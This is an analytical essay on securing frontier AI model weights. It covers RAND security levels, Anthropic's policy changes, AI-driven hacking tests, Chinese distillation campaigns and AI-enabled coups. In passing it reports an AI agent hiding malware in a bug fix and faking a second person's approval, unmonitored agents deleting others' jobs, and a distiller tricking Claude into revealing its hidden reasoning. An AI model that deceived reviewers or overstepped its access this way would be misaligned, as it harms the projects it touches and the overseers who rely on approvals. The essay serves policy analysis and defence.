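Anthropic has published more about its weight security than most of its rivals, so outsiders can compare its promises with its practice. In May 2025 it activated its *AI Safety Level 3* (ASL-3) protections, a level on its own scale, not RAND's. The company committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and states using untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded states that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

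Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs. For SL3, RAND recommends 5% of employees or two dozen people, whichever is larger, so Anthropic narrowly met the recommendation. At the same percentage, a company needs about 1,900 employees to have the security team of 100 that RAND recommends for SL4, so staff numbers are probably not what keeps a large laboratory from reaching that level.

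About a week before activating the protections, Anthropic narrowed them. Its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them (Anthropic, 2026). The company defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

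The unhappy engineer in the earlier example would therefore fall outside the standard, although RAND expects SL3 to stop her. This difference alone might explain a rating just below SL3. Anthropic no longer promises to stop such people, but it still tries to by requiring them to get a colleague's approval before they reach the weights.

A critic argued online that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the narrower standard. Anthropic serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees run the machines that hold the weights. These companies also build or sell rival AI, and the standard is supposed to stop corporate espionage. Either Anthropic can resist a determined team inside its own cloud provider, which the critic thought unlikely, or the policy counts such people as "sophisticated insiders", which few readers would guess.

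Someone replying on the company's side doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. The critic called this irrelevant, because a thief by definition goes beyond what is authorised. The critic argued that the number of people who could reach the machines physically or digitally mattered more, and thought at least hundreds had both the opportunity and a motive, but neither side persuaded the other.

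The critic is more convincing about how many people could attempt a theft than about how many could succeed, which depends on the partners' controls. Anthropic requires partners to log activity, guard against insiders and get approval before deploying models, but outsiders cannot check how well these controls work. Confidential computing would reduce, but not end, the company's need to trust its partners' employees.

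### Fewer fixed rules, more reporting

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced most of this framework. Earlier versions combined broad goals with lists of required controls, which Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) calls "overly rigid". The company kept the ASL-3 goal and its exclusions but dropped the lists. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. A later amendment lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request an outside review of these reports.

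Security teams need to replace outdated controls without rewriting a public policy each time, but this flexibility leaves outsiders with fewer specific promises to hold the company to. The risk reports only partly make up for this. The August edition lists ten controls, including outflow limits and hourly logins for privileged accounts, but Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them and did not say which six. Those caveats would help a thief, but they would also help anyone trying to judge the company's security.

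Anthropic also changed its reason for leaving out state attackers. In May 2025 it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. By February 2026 it said that defence against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The earlier reason would be hard to maintain for a model that can find zero-days.

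Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own practice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) summarises version 3.4 of the company's policy, which recommends that developers prevent weight theft from significantly raising the risk of catastrophe, even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to completing its plans and that they would be inadequate anyway, though mainly because of dangers other than theft.

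The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, and during development if the model reaches "Critical". It lists types of security control but does not name a class of attacker they must stop. By contrast, the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refer directly to RAND's levels. They recommend SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google adds that one company's security is worth much less if its competitors do not match it. That is true, since a thief can choose the weakest target, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

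### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

In May 2024, RAND called for investments in weight security "starting today". Two and a half years later, the best-documented laboratories are around SL3. If the SL5 Task Force keeps to its timetable, including six months for activation, the first SL5 laboratory could be running between early 2028 and mid-2030.

SL4 needs fewer inventions, because a company can already buy slow cables, separate its machines and hire more security staff. The difficulty is doing this without stopping research or the service that pays for it. As a rough guess, a laboratory that made SL4 a priority could plausibly reach it in one to two years. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on isolated networks, and described its limits on outgoing data as a step in that direction.

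At SL5, chips take longest, because a laboratory that wants protected memory has to wait for a new design, production and testing. Secure buildings also take years, and vetting someone for a high-level government clearance often takes more than half a year. Most software changes are quicker. Some invented durations show why extra money may not help much:

| Part of the work | Ordinary pace | With a sprint |
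|---|---|---|
| Chips with new protections | 36 months | 30 months |
| Secure buildings | 24 months | 12 months |
| Vetted staff | 12 months | 4 months |
| Software and procedures | 12 months | 6 months |
| Everything, done in parallel | 36 months | 30 months |

In this example the sprint at least halves the time for everything except the chips, yet SL5 arrives only a sixth sooner. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a national sprint to SL5. Judging by the table, such a sprint should start by ordering chips, perhaps with a government guarantee to buy them. The government could also speed up vetting. A less secure version of SL5 might use existing chips behind stronger walls, and would be ready earlier.

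Data centres now under construction could make the problem worse. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study that concluded that all the new American data centres, on which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, are open to Chinese spying. Those buildings will still be in use in 2029. Putting a model's weights in one new, secure building might be cheaper than rebuilding every data centre, but then the others could not run that model.

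Some experts think even finished SL5 protections would fail, because a state that makes a theft its top priority can keep trying for years. They may be right, but a laboratory does not have to protect a model forever. It has to protect it until equally capable models are available elsewhere. Suppose that takes seven months, and that the chance of theft in any month stays constant. If the defences hold for 24 months on average, the chance of losing the model during those seven months is

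1 − e^(−7/24) ≈ 25%.

If the defences hold for only six months on average, the figure is 69%. Defences that are certain to fail eventually can still prevent most of the harm, unless an intruder stays hidden, because one break-in would then give access to every later model. Finding and removing intruders therefore matters as much as keeping them out.

### Attacks are getting cheaper

Laboratories will have less time to secure their weights if AI improves attacks faster than they improve their defences. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy was the institute's most difficult simulated company network. Its designers had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security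 research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, was $168.

The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. Laboratories are unlikely to have moved up a whole security level in those eight months.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real laboratory has people and software watching for intruders, and they may easily notice a fast AI agent. Zero Energy also had no guards, no second person approving access and no 2-terabyte file to extract. The test therefore shows that a model can do the hacking part of a theft cheaply, but not that it could steal a frontier model for $168.

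Even so, the price undermines RAND's attacker categories. An OC1 amateur's budget of up to $1,000 would pay for five such runs, an OC2 operation's for 59, and an OC3 operation's for nearly 6,000. RAND could treat amateurs as a minor threat because skilled hackers were scarce and expensive. A model that supplies the skill would let an amateur attack like a professional, and a laboratory that met SL3 in 2024 could fall below it without changing anything. For now, OpenAI and its approved testers control the version of Astra without safeguards, but other developers are close to building comparable models.

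AI agents have also carried out the kinds of deception that security rules are meant to catch. In July 2026 the institute gave models internet access and set them a hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs they acted against real targets. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 offered a software project a genuine bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside, then used a second account to fake another person's approval. A laboratory that requires two people to approve access relies on the second person being real. Physical security keys make this harder to fake inside a company than on a public website, but the laboratory also runs software written by outside projects that may not use them.

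According to the same commentary, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to defend. It keeps adding computing power at providers whose security varies, and models improve faster than defences do. Stronger checks on customers and distillation also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws first. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it gave early access to a coalition that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security. Much of the software in a laboratory comes from companies like these, so their fixes protect the weights too.

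Defenders must fix flaws as well as find them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey in which only 15% of organisations with industrial control systems installed updates at least once a month. War on the Rocks points out that most water utilities and hospital networks cannot afford enough security staff to act quickly on what Mythos might find. AI laboratories are much better placed because they have money, engineers and the newest models, and SL3 requires them to install critical fixes within two days.

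A simple model shows what would have to happen for AI to help the defence on balance. Suppose a laboratory's systems have 50 serious flaws. The defender finds and fixes a share p of them, and the attacker then has a chance q of finding each remaining one. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one way in is

1 − (1 − q(1 − p))⁵⁰.

| Illustrative case | p | q | Chance of a way in |
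|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 2% | 39% |
| Attack and defence both five times better | 90% | 10% | 39% |
| Defence pulls ahead | 99% | 10% | 5% |
| Attack pulls ahead | 90% | 50% | 92% |

In the second row, the defender leaves a fifth as many flaws but the attacker is five times as likely to find each one, so the two changes cancel out. A laboratory could reach the third row if it used a new model to search its own systems before anyone else had an equivalent. The advantage would last only until others caught up. It would also help only if the laboratory could fix the flaws it found, and nobody can patch a chip's physical design.

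More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an August 2026 open letter of a "limited window" for defending against AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Defenders may have the advantage once the easy flaws are fixed, because old software has a finite number of them. But laboratories constantly write new code, much of it with AI, and each change can introduce more flaws.

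AI can also help detect insider threats. Anthropic's planned "eyes on everything" system would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious conduct by people or models. The system is far from complete. In the period Anthropic's August report covers, monitoring software checked only 0.2% of one large category of internal model use, which included all the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk estimate. Unmonitored AI agents also ran on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company noticed only because one of them deleted other people's jobs.

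AI will probably help most against criminals, who rely on known flaws and stolen passwords. A state can turn to bribery and tampered equipment when hacking gets harder, and none of this software can rule out a physical implant or prove that a trusted engineer will stay honest.

### Why companies spend too little

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that laboratories' spending on security did not match what they said about the dangers of their models. A company can believe its own warnings and still underspend, because other people would bear most of the damage from a theft.

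Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. Better security would cost the developer $1 billion a year and reduce the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%. The developer's expected losses would fall by 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million a year, so it would lose money on the investment. Expected losses for society as a whole, including the developer, would fall by 5% of $55 billion, or $2.75 billion a year.

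ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same reviews, warns that stronger protection could cost the companies dearly. Besides adding to the security budget, tighter controls could slow a company's research, and a rival may then release a better model first. Customers can compare models within minutes but cannot see how well a company guards its weights, and an undiscovered theft does not hurt the company's reputation.

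Companies often argue that they cannot slow down because China would catch up. Harris called this "an illusion" in 2024. The argument is a weak reason to neglect security, since China may steal the model a company develops with the time it saves. But security work is certain to take time from research, even though a theft might never happen, and managers with competitors at home may care more about those competitors than about China.

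### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. They can be fined up to $1 million for breaking the law, including by not following their own framework. But the law sets no minimum level of security for weights, so a company that promised only SL2 and delivered it could comply.

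California's SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so that provision does not require a company to report a theft that has not yet harmed anyone. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

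European law is stricter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains this duty in more detail. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. They must also report serious breaches, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been injured. The code does not require them to reach SL4. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

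The US federal government came closest to regulating weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted exports of the most capable closed models and set security conditions for some data centres abroad. The department rescinded the rule that May. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passes a federal law at least as strict as the company's strongest proposals on catastrophic risk.

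A law could narrow the gap between private and public benefit by requiring every developer of sufficiently dangerous models to meet a minimum level of security, so that careful companies would not fall behind. Regulators would need to inspect systems confidentially, because published details would help thieves, and to keep raising the minimum as attacks improved. A legal minimum could give chip makers confidence that customers will pay for protected memory, though it cannot speed up chip production.

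### Can a delay buy enough time?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

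Six weeks is long enough to delete unnecessary copies, end exceptions to the rules, extend monitoring and test a limit on outgoing data. Engineers can make such changes more easily before a large training run than during one. The delay also postpones the creation of weights that would be more tempting to steal than the current ones. But it does not protect the models Anthropic has already trained, whose weights remain on its partners' machines.

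The six-week training delay is very short compared with the time SL5 needs. About 108 weeks remain until the end of 2028, so covering them would take 18 such delays in a row. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

A longer pause by one company would mostly give the lead to its competitors, whose security may be no better. Anthropic says security must mature faster than capabilities advance, so it supports a coordinated approach to pacing that others can verify. If every leading American laboratory paused for a year, SL4 security might catch up with the models it has to protect. But the American lead over China is only six to nine months by the estimate given earlier. A pause long enough to finish SL5 would last several times longer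 than that, and would erase the lead unless Chinese developers paused too.

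## Ways to dangerous capability without stolen weights

Better security at the laboratories is worth its cost only if someone who wants a dangerous model cannot get an equally good one elsewhere (premise 6). There are four routes besides stealing the weights: a company can train an imitation on a model's answers, anyone can download an open-weight model, a spy can steal research methods, and a customer or intruder can misuse the developer's own service. None is quite as good as having the developer's weights, but for some misusers the difference hardly matters.

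### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. For each token of a saved answer, the training software computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. The penalty falls from 2.3 to 0.2 as training raises that probability from 10% to 80%. Over billions of tokens, the student comes to behave more like the teacher, even if the two have different architectures, and the student's developer never needs to see the teacher's weights.

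Companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. Academics also distil commercial models for research. The controversy is about companies that secretly distil a rival's model in violation of its terms of use.

A student model learns best what its teacher's answers show. Step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows how the teacher reached a solution, so developers try to hide it. Anthropic's service gives customers a coded reference to Claude's full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, got round this by saving the reference, opening a new session and inducing Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another laboratory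 tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then scaled up the few that worked.

Distillation is worse at copying whatever the answers don't reveal, and a small student model may be unable to learn the teacher's hardest skills. The distiller also needs continued access to the teacher. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called this a "fragile" foundation because American companies are getting better at detecting distillers, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilled reasoning can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the saved answers contain little about either subject.

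The teacher's filters and account checks do not carry over to the student. A student trained on refusals would learn to refuse, but the distiller decides which answers to keep and can discard the refusals. Anthropic reports that its safeguards do not transfer, and although it has a commercial interest in saying so, the way distillation works gives little reason to doubt it.

### The Chinese distillation campaigns

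On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and K3, and that DeepSeek had used a dozen.

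Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly avoided detection by spreading their requests over many accounts and cloud providers, and by using resellers whose systems hide who is asking. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They advised American developers to improve detection, change what suspicious users receive and share intelligence with one another.

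Anthropic's own report, published the same month, covers seven Chinese companies, including all those in the advisory except StepFun. It gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
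| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These numbers are far larger than the earlier ones. In February, Anthropic accused three smaller companies of a combined 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, it told American officials in June that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million since April. Either the traffic grew very quickly over the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

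Some of the traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot had also kept some of the exchanges for training.

None of the defences against exfiltration would stop this. If Alibaba's answers averaged 500 tokens, which is a guess, they came to about 75 billion tokens, or 300 gigabytes of text. That is 15% of the size of the example model, and all of the text left as ordinary answers to customers. Export controls don't help either. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through a programming interface "is not exporting the model".

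China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence. The ministry had already rejected the accusations about Kimi K3 in July, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry argued that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that Chinese releases followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them.

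The companies have said less in response. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June accusation. The Chinese financial news report *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (华尔街见闻) quotes Randy Xia of Moonshot, who pointed out that Anthropic released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also saw no proof that K3 was distilled, and that some credited its own technical innovations.

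Xia's timeline is a good argument against Fable being K3's main source. But it doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers, and it doesn't apply to older models, which Moonshot could have been distilling for months. The American accusers' case is also incomplete, because the number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried but doesn't measure how much its model improved as a result.

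A company that successfully distills a model has its own weights, which nobody can take back, and only the safeguards it chooses to add. But distillation requires a capable student model, many chips, skilled engineers and thousands of fake accounts. A terrorist group has none of these and would have to wait for a company to publish a distilled model, as several of the accused companies do with their models.

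Distillation also requires a teacher model that the public can use. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not public. It did see Z.ai try to copy Fable's hacking abilities, give up because of the safeguards, and switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, where it thought the safeguards were weaker. Safeguards can therefore protect a model from distillation, but a distiller will switch to whichever comparable model has the weakest ones. Z.ai's next model was GLM-5.3, whose hacking abilities Anthropic put in the same class as Mythos's.

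### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) gave to a congressional committee. Epoch compared countries rather than open and closed models, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, so seven months is a reasonable estimate of how long the public waits for a free equivalent of a frontier model. The wait may now be shorter for hacking, since Anthropic's judgement of GLM-5.3 came about five months after Mythos Preview's first successes in British tests.

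If a free model matches a stolen one after L months, even perfect security keeps the ability out of a thief's hands for only about L months. The true figure can be higher or lower. If L is seven months, counted from release, and a laboratory finishes a model two months before releasing it, someone who stole it immediately would be nine months ahead of the free models. If the thief would have needed five months to get in, security delays them by only four months. The benefit recurs with each new model, so a laboratory that protects every one keeps people without access seven months behind for as long as the lag lasts.

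What the delay is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer shares it with defenders on the first day. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, the number left after L months is

1,000 × 0.5^(L/2).

Some organisations install fixes much more slowly, so the last column assumes that they take a year to deal with half.

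| Months until misusers have an equal model | Flaws left, halving every 2 months | Flaws left, halving every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (theft on the first day) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 707 | 944 |
| 3 | 354 | 841 |
| 7 | 88 | 667 |
| 12 | 16 | 500 |

During a seven-month delay, operators of well-maintained systems fix more than 90% of their security flaws, but a water utility that rarely updates anything fixes only a third. Such utilities might best use the time to disconnect equipment from the internet, which doesn't require a fix for each flaw.

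A seven-month delay is less useful against biological weapons, and it only postpones the danger if nobody prepares. In that time, companies that make synthetic DNA could tighten their screening of orders, and governments could buy masks and improve disease surveillance. Developing and testing a new vaccine and building enough factories to supply it would usually take longer.

Some people doubt that open-weight models lagged far behind even Mythos Preview. After Anthropic announced the model, they claimed that small open-weight models could already find some of the same flaws. Critics replied that it is much easier to recognise a flaw in a passage of code that someone has already picked out than to find it in a whole program.

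The critics' point is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (short pieces of code), five of which contain a serious flaw. A small model that flags 80% of the flawed functions and 10% of the sound ones would find four of the five flaws, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check everything it flagged. A stronger model can do the checking itself by trying to build a working attack. A skilled team could get some of the same benefit by combining a small model with automatic testing, so the claim may be partly true for experts, but it is much less true for novices, who would not know which alarms to believe.

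To the extent the claim is right, guarding Mythos's weights could not have stopped others from finding those flaws. The weights still mattered for the flaws only Mythos could find, and for turning flaws into attacks.

### Stealing the ideas

A spy could steal the methods a laboratory uses to build its models without taking the weights. In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods *algorithmic insights*. They include ways of designing and training a model, cheap techniques for improving it after training, and ways of getting better answers when it runs.

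Such methods can be worth a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. If a laboratory were two years ahead in methods and kept all of them secret, a rival that stole them could match its results with

0.5^(24/8) = 1/8

of the computing it would otherwise need. A training run that would have cost the rival $200 million would then cost $25 million. Real laboratories publish some methods and rediscover one another's, so the saving would probably be smaller.

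The report draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, and lists 44 ways to steal an insight, grouped into the nine categories RAND used for weights. Most also appear in the list for weights, but six are new, and most of those depend on people talking or on someone watching them work. The new methods include drawing an employee out in conversation, hiring or befriending former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered several of the 44 methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and exploiting the carelessness of former staff.

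The five *insight security levels* (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to RAND's five classes of attacker. Each adds to the protections for weights at the same level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection on important computers |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices |
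| ISL4 | Ordinary state operations | Soundproof rooms, strict travel rules, reviews of social media posts |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | No remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment, living quarters on site |

The higher levels place much greater demands on researchers than the equivalent levels for weights. Most staff can use weights without being able to copy them, but a researcher has to understand a method to use it, and still knows it after leaving work. An outflow limit would not stop a 300-word description of the method either, since that is only about 2 kilobytes, a billionth of the size of the example model.

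The most valuable ideas are not necessarily the hardest to steal. Experts at the workshop said that even an idea as important as attention, the central mechanism of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A company might therefore reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow, because it may be able to reach SL4 for its weights without imposing military-style security on the whole company. Most of the experts from intelligence agencies thought shielded and soundproof rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

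Stealing ideas instead of weights suits only some thieves. Weights work immediately, while a training method is useless without chips, data and engineers. A state or large company that has these may prefer the method, since it will improve every model built afterwards. Someone planning a single attack would get very little from it. The exception is a cheap technique for improving a finished model, which a small team could use to make an almost dangerous open-weight model dangerous.

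### Misusing the developer's own copy

The fourth route is to use the model where it already runs, by getting round its safeguards or by using someone else's account. Anthropic reports that criminals it links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole access keys for AI services from a victim's software suppliers, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A suspected Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products detected it, and targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine.

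These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards or fewer users. Attackers can evidently do plenty of harm with a weaker model, even through an account that the company could close at any moment.

How much does the chance of losing the account matter? In OpenAI's test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used known cybersecurity jailbreaks. Suppose that each attempt therefore has an independent 8.5% chance of success. Ten attempts would then succeed at least once 59% of the time, and a persistent user would get an answer eventually. Now suppose that each failure also carries a 20% chance of a ban. The chance of getting an answer before losing the account is

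0.085 ÷ (1 − 0.915 × 0.8) ≈ 32%.

Someone with ten accounts would still succeed 98% of the time. Bans work only if new accounts are hard to open, and the distillers opened thousands. One forbidden answer is also rarely enough for a biological attacker. They would need help at many steps and would risk a ban at each one, a risk that someone who stole the weights would not face.

In spring 2026 contractors gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. They took no weights but used the model where it was already running, so no outflow limit or sealed module would have stopped them. Preventing this kind of access depends on checking who is sending the prompts, which gets harder with every partner whose staff and suppliers can reach the model.

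The incident shows that a small, trusted group of users is not necessarily secure. It was still much less serious than a theft of the weights would have been, because Anthropic could cut off the contractors' access. Its September report, which covers that spring, found no malicious hacking with Mythos models.

### When guarding the weights makes the most difference

People who put weight security first can accept that all four routes exist and still argue that the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, and that delaying others' access to them has value. Events in 2026 mostly support this view. Mythos Preview and Astra were both closed models when they set new records for hacking, and the weaknesses in internet cryptography were found using models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. The public can't download any of these models, and it can't distil the unreleased ones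 because it can't query them.

The relevant quantity is *marginal risk*, the risk that a theft adds to what people could already do without it. Let t be the chance that someone steals the weights at the start. Let h be the monthly chance of catastrophe if misusers have the stolen model, and b the monthly chance if they have only the best alternative. While these chances are small, perfect weight security lowers the total risk by about

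t × (h − b) × L.

If t is 20%, h is 1%, b is 0.2% and L is seven months, the reduction is 1.1 percentage points. If the best alternative is nearly as dangerous, with b at 0.9%, the reduction falls to 0.14 points. These numbers are invented, and the calculation omits any improvement in defences during the delay, which could be the larger benefit.

The gap between h and b depends on the type of attack as well as the quality of the model. Someone planning a biological attack needs a model that is good enough, and once a free model passes that point, stealing a better one may add little. Hackers, by contrast, compete with defenders who also have AI. If a free model only matches last spring's best, defenders will already have used newer models to search their software for flaws, so a stolen copy of the newest model keeps much of its advantage over free ones.

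Weight security therefore matters most for a new model that its developer has not released, especially if defenders are using the model to prepare, and least for a model that free ones have already matched, where theft would mainly hurt the developer's profits. A laboratory could save money and inconvenience by giving its newest models the strictest protection and relaxing the rules for old ones. It would have to choose those old models carefully because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and the laboratory may still be using those methods in its next model.

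## Misuse by those who hold the weights lawfully

Even if a laboratory protects its newest model perfectly from theft, some people can still run it. If a model serves whoever runs it (premise 1), it serves a chief executive or a defence minister as readily as a thief, and better security doesn't stop lawful holders from misusing it. In the earlier formula, the risk they pose is part of e, which doesn't fall when theft becomes less likely.

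Misuse by people who lawfully hold the weights is a different problem from theft by a dishonest engineer. RAND's security levels mainly restrict copying, but a chief executive could misuse an unrestricted model through an approved interface without copying anything. A company could therefore meet most of RAND's requirements and still let one person use its most dangerous model for anything.

### Two laboratories

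Two hypothetical laboratories have equally capable models. The first has perfect security against weight theft, but its chief executive can direct an unrestricted version alone without anyone finding out. The second has weaker security, and a state or a skilled gang might steal its model, but nobody there, including the chief executive, can direct an unrestricted version without colleagues knowing.

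Which laboratory is safer depends partly on the kind of catastrophe. A chief executive has little to gain from an epidemic, while some thieves might want one, so the first laboratory offers better protection against biological attacks. But a chief executive is much better placed than most thieves to seize power, because he or she already has far more chips and engineers than a gang with 25 rented accelerators, and may have customers in government.

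The answer may also change as models improve. These chances of catastrophe are invented:

| Models | Laboratory | Terrorist or criminal attack | Seizure of power | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | First (perfect security) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Today's | Second (no secret use) | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Able to replace soldiers and officials | First (perfect security) | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
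| Able to replace soldiers and officials | Second (no secret use) | 2% | 1% | 3% |

As long as no model can staff an army or a ministry, the first laboratory is about ten times safer. Once models can, the second is safer if the chance that the first laboratory's chief executive seizes power is above about 2.9%. Someone who trusts the chief executive and every possible successor could reasonably put the chance lower. Someone who expects thieves to publish the weights online would raise the 2%.

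The second laboratory also depends on colleagues who object to wrongdoing. If ten people know about it and each independently has a 20% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the chief executive has picked ten loyal people with a 2% chance each, that chance falls to 18%.

### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for worrying about lawful holders in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A coup can fail when the people it relies on refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy.

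A political or military leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure until too few people remain to refuse an illegal order.

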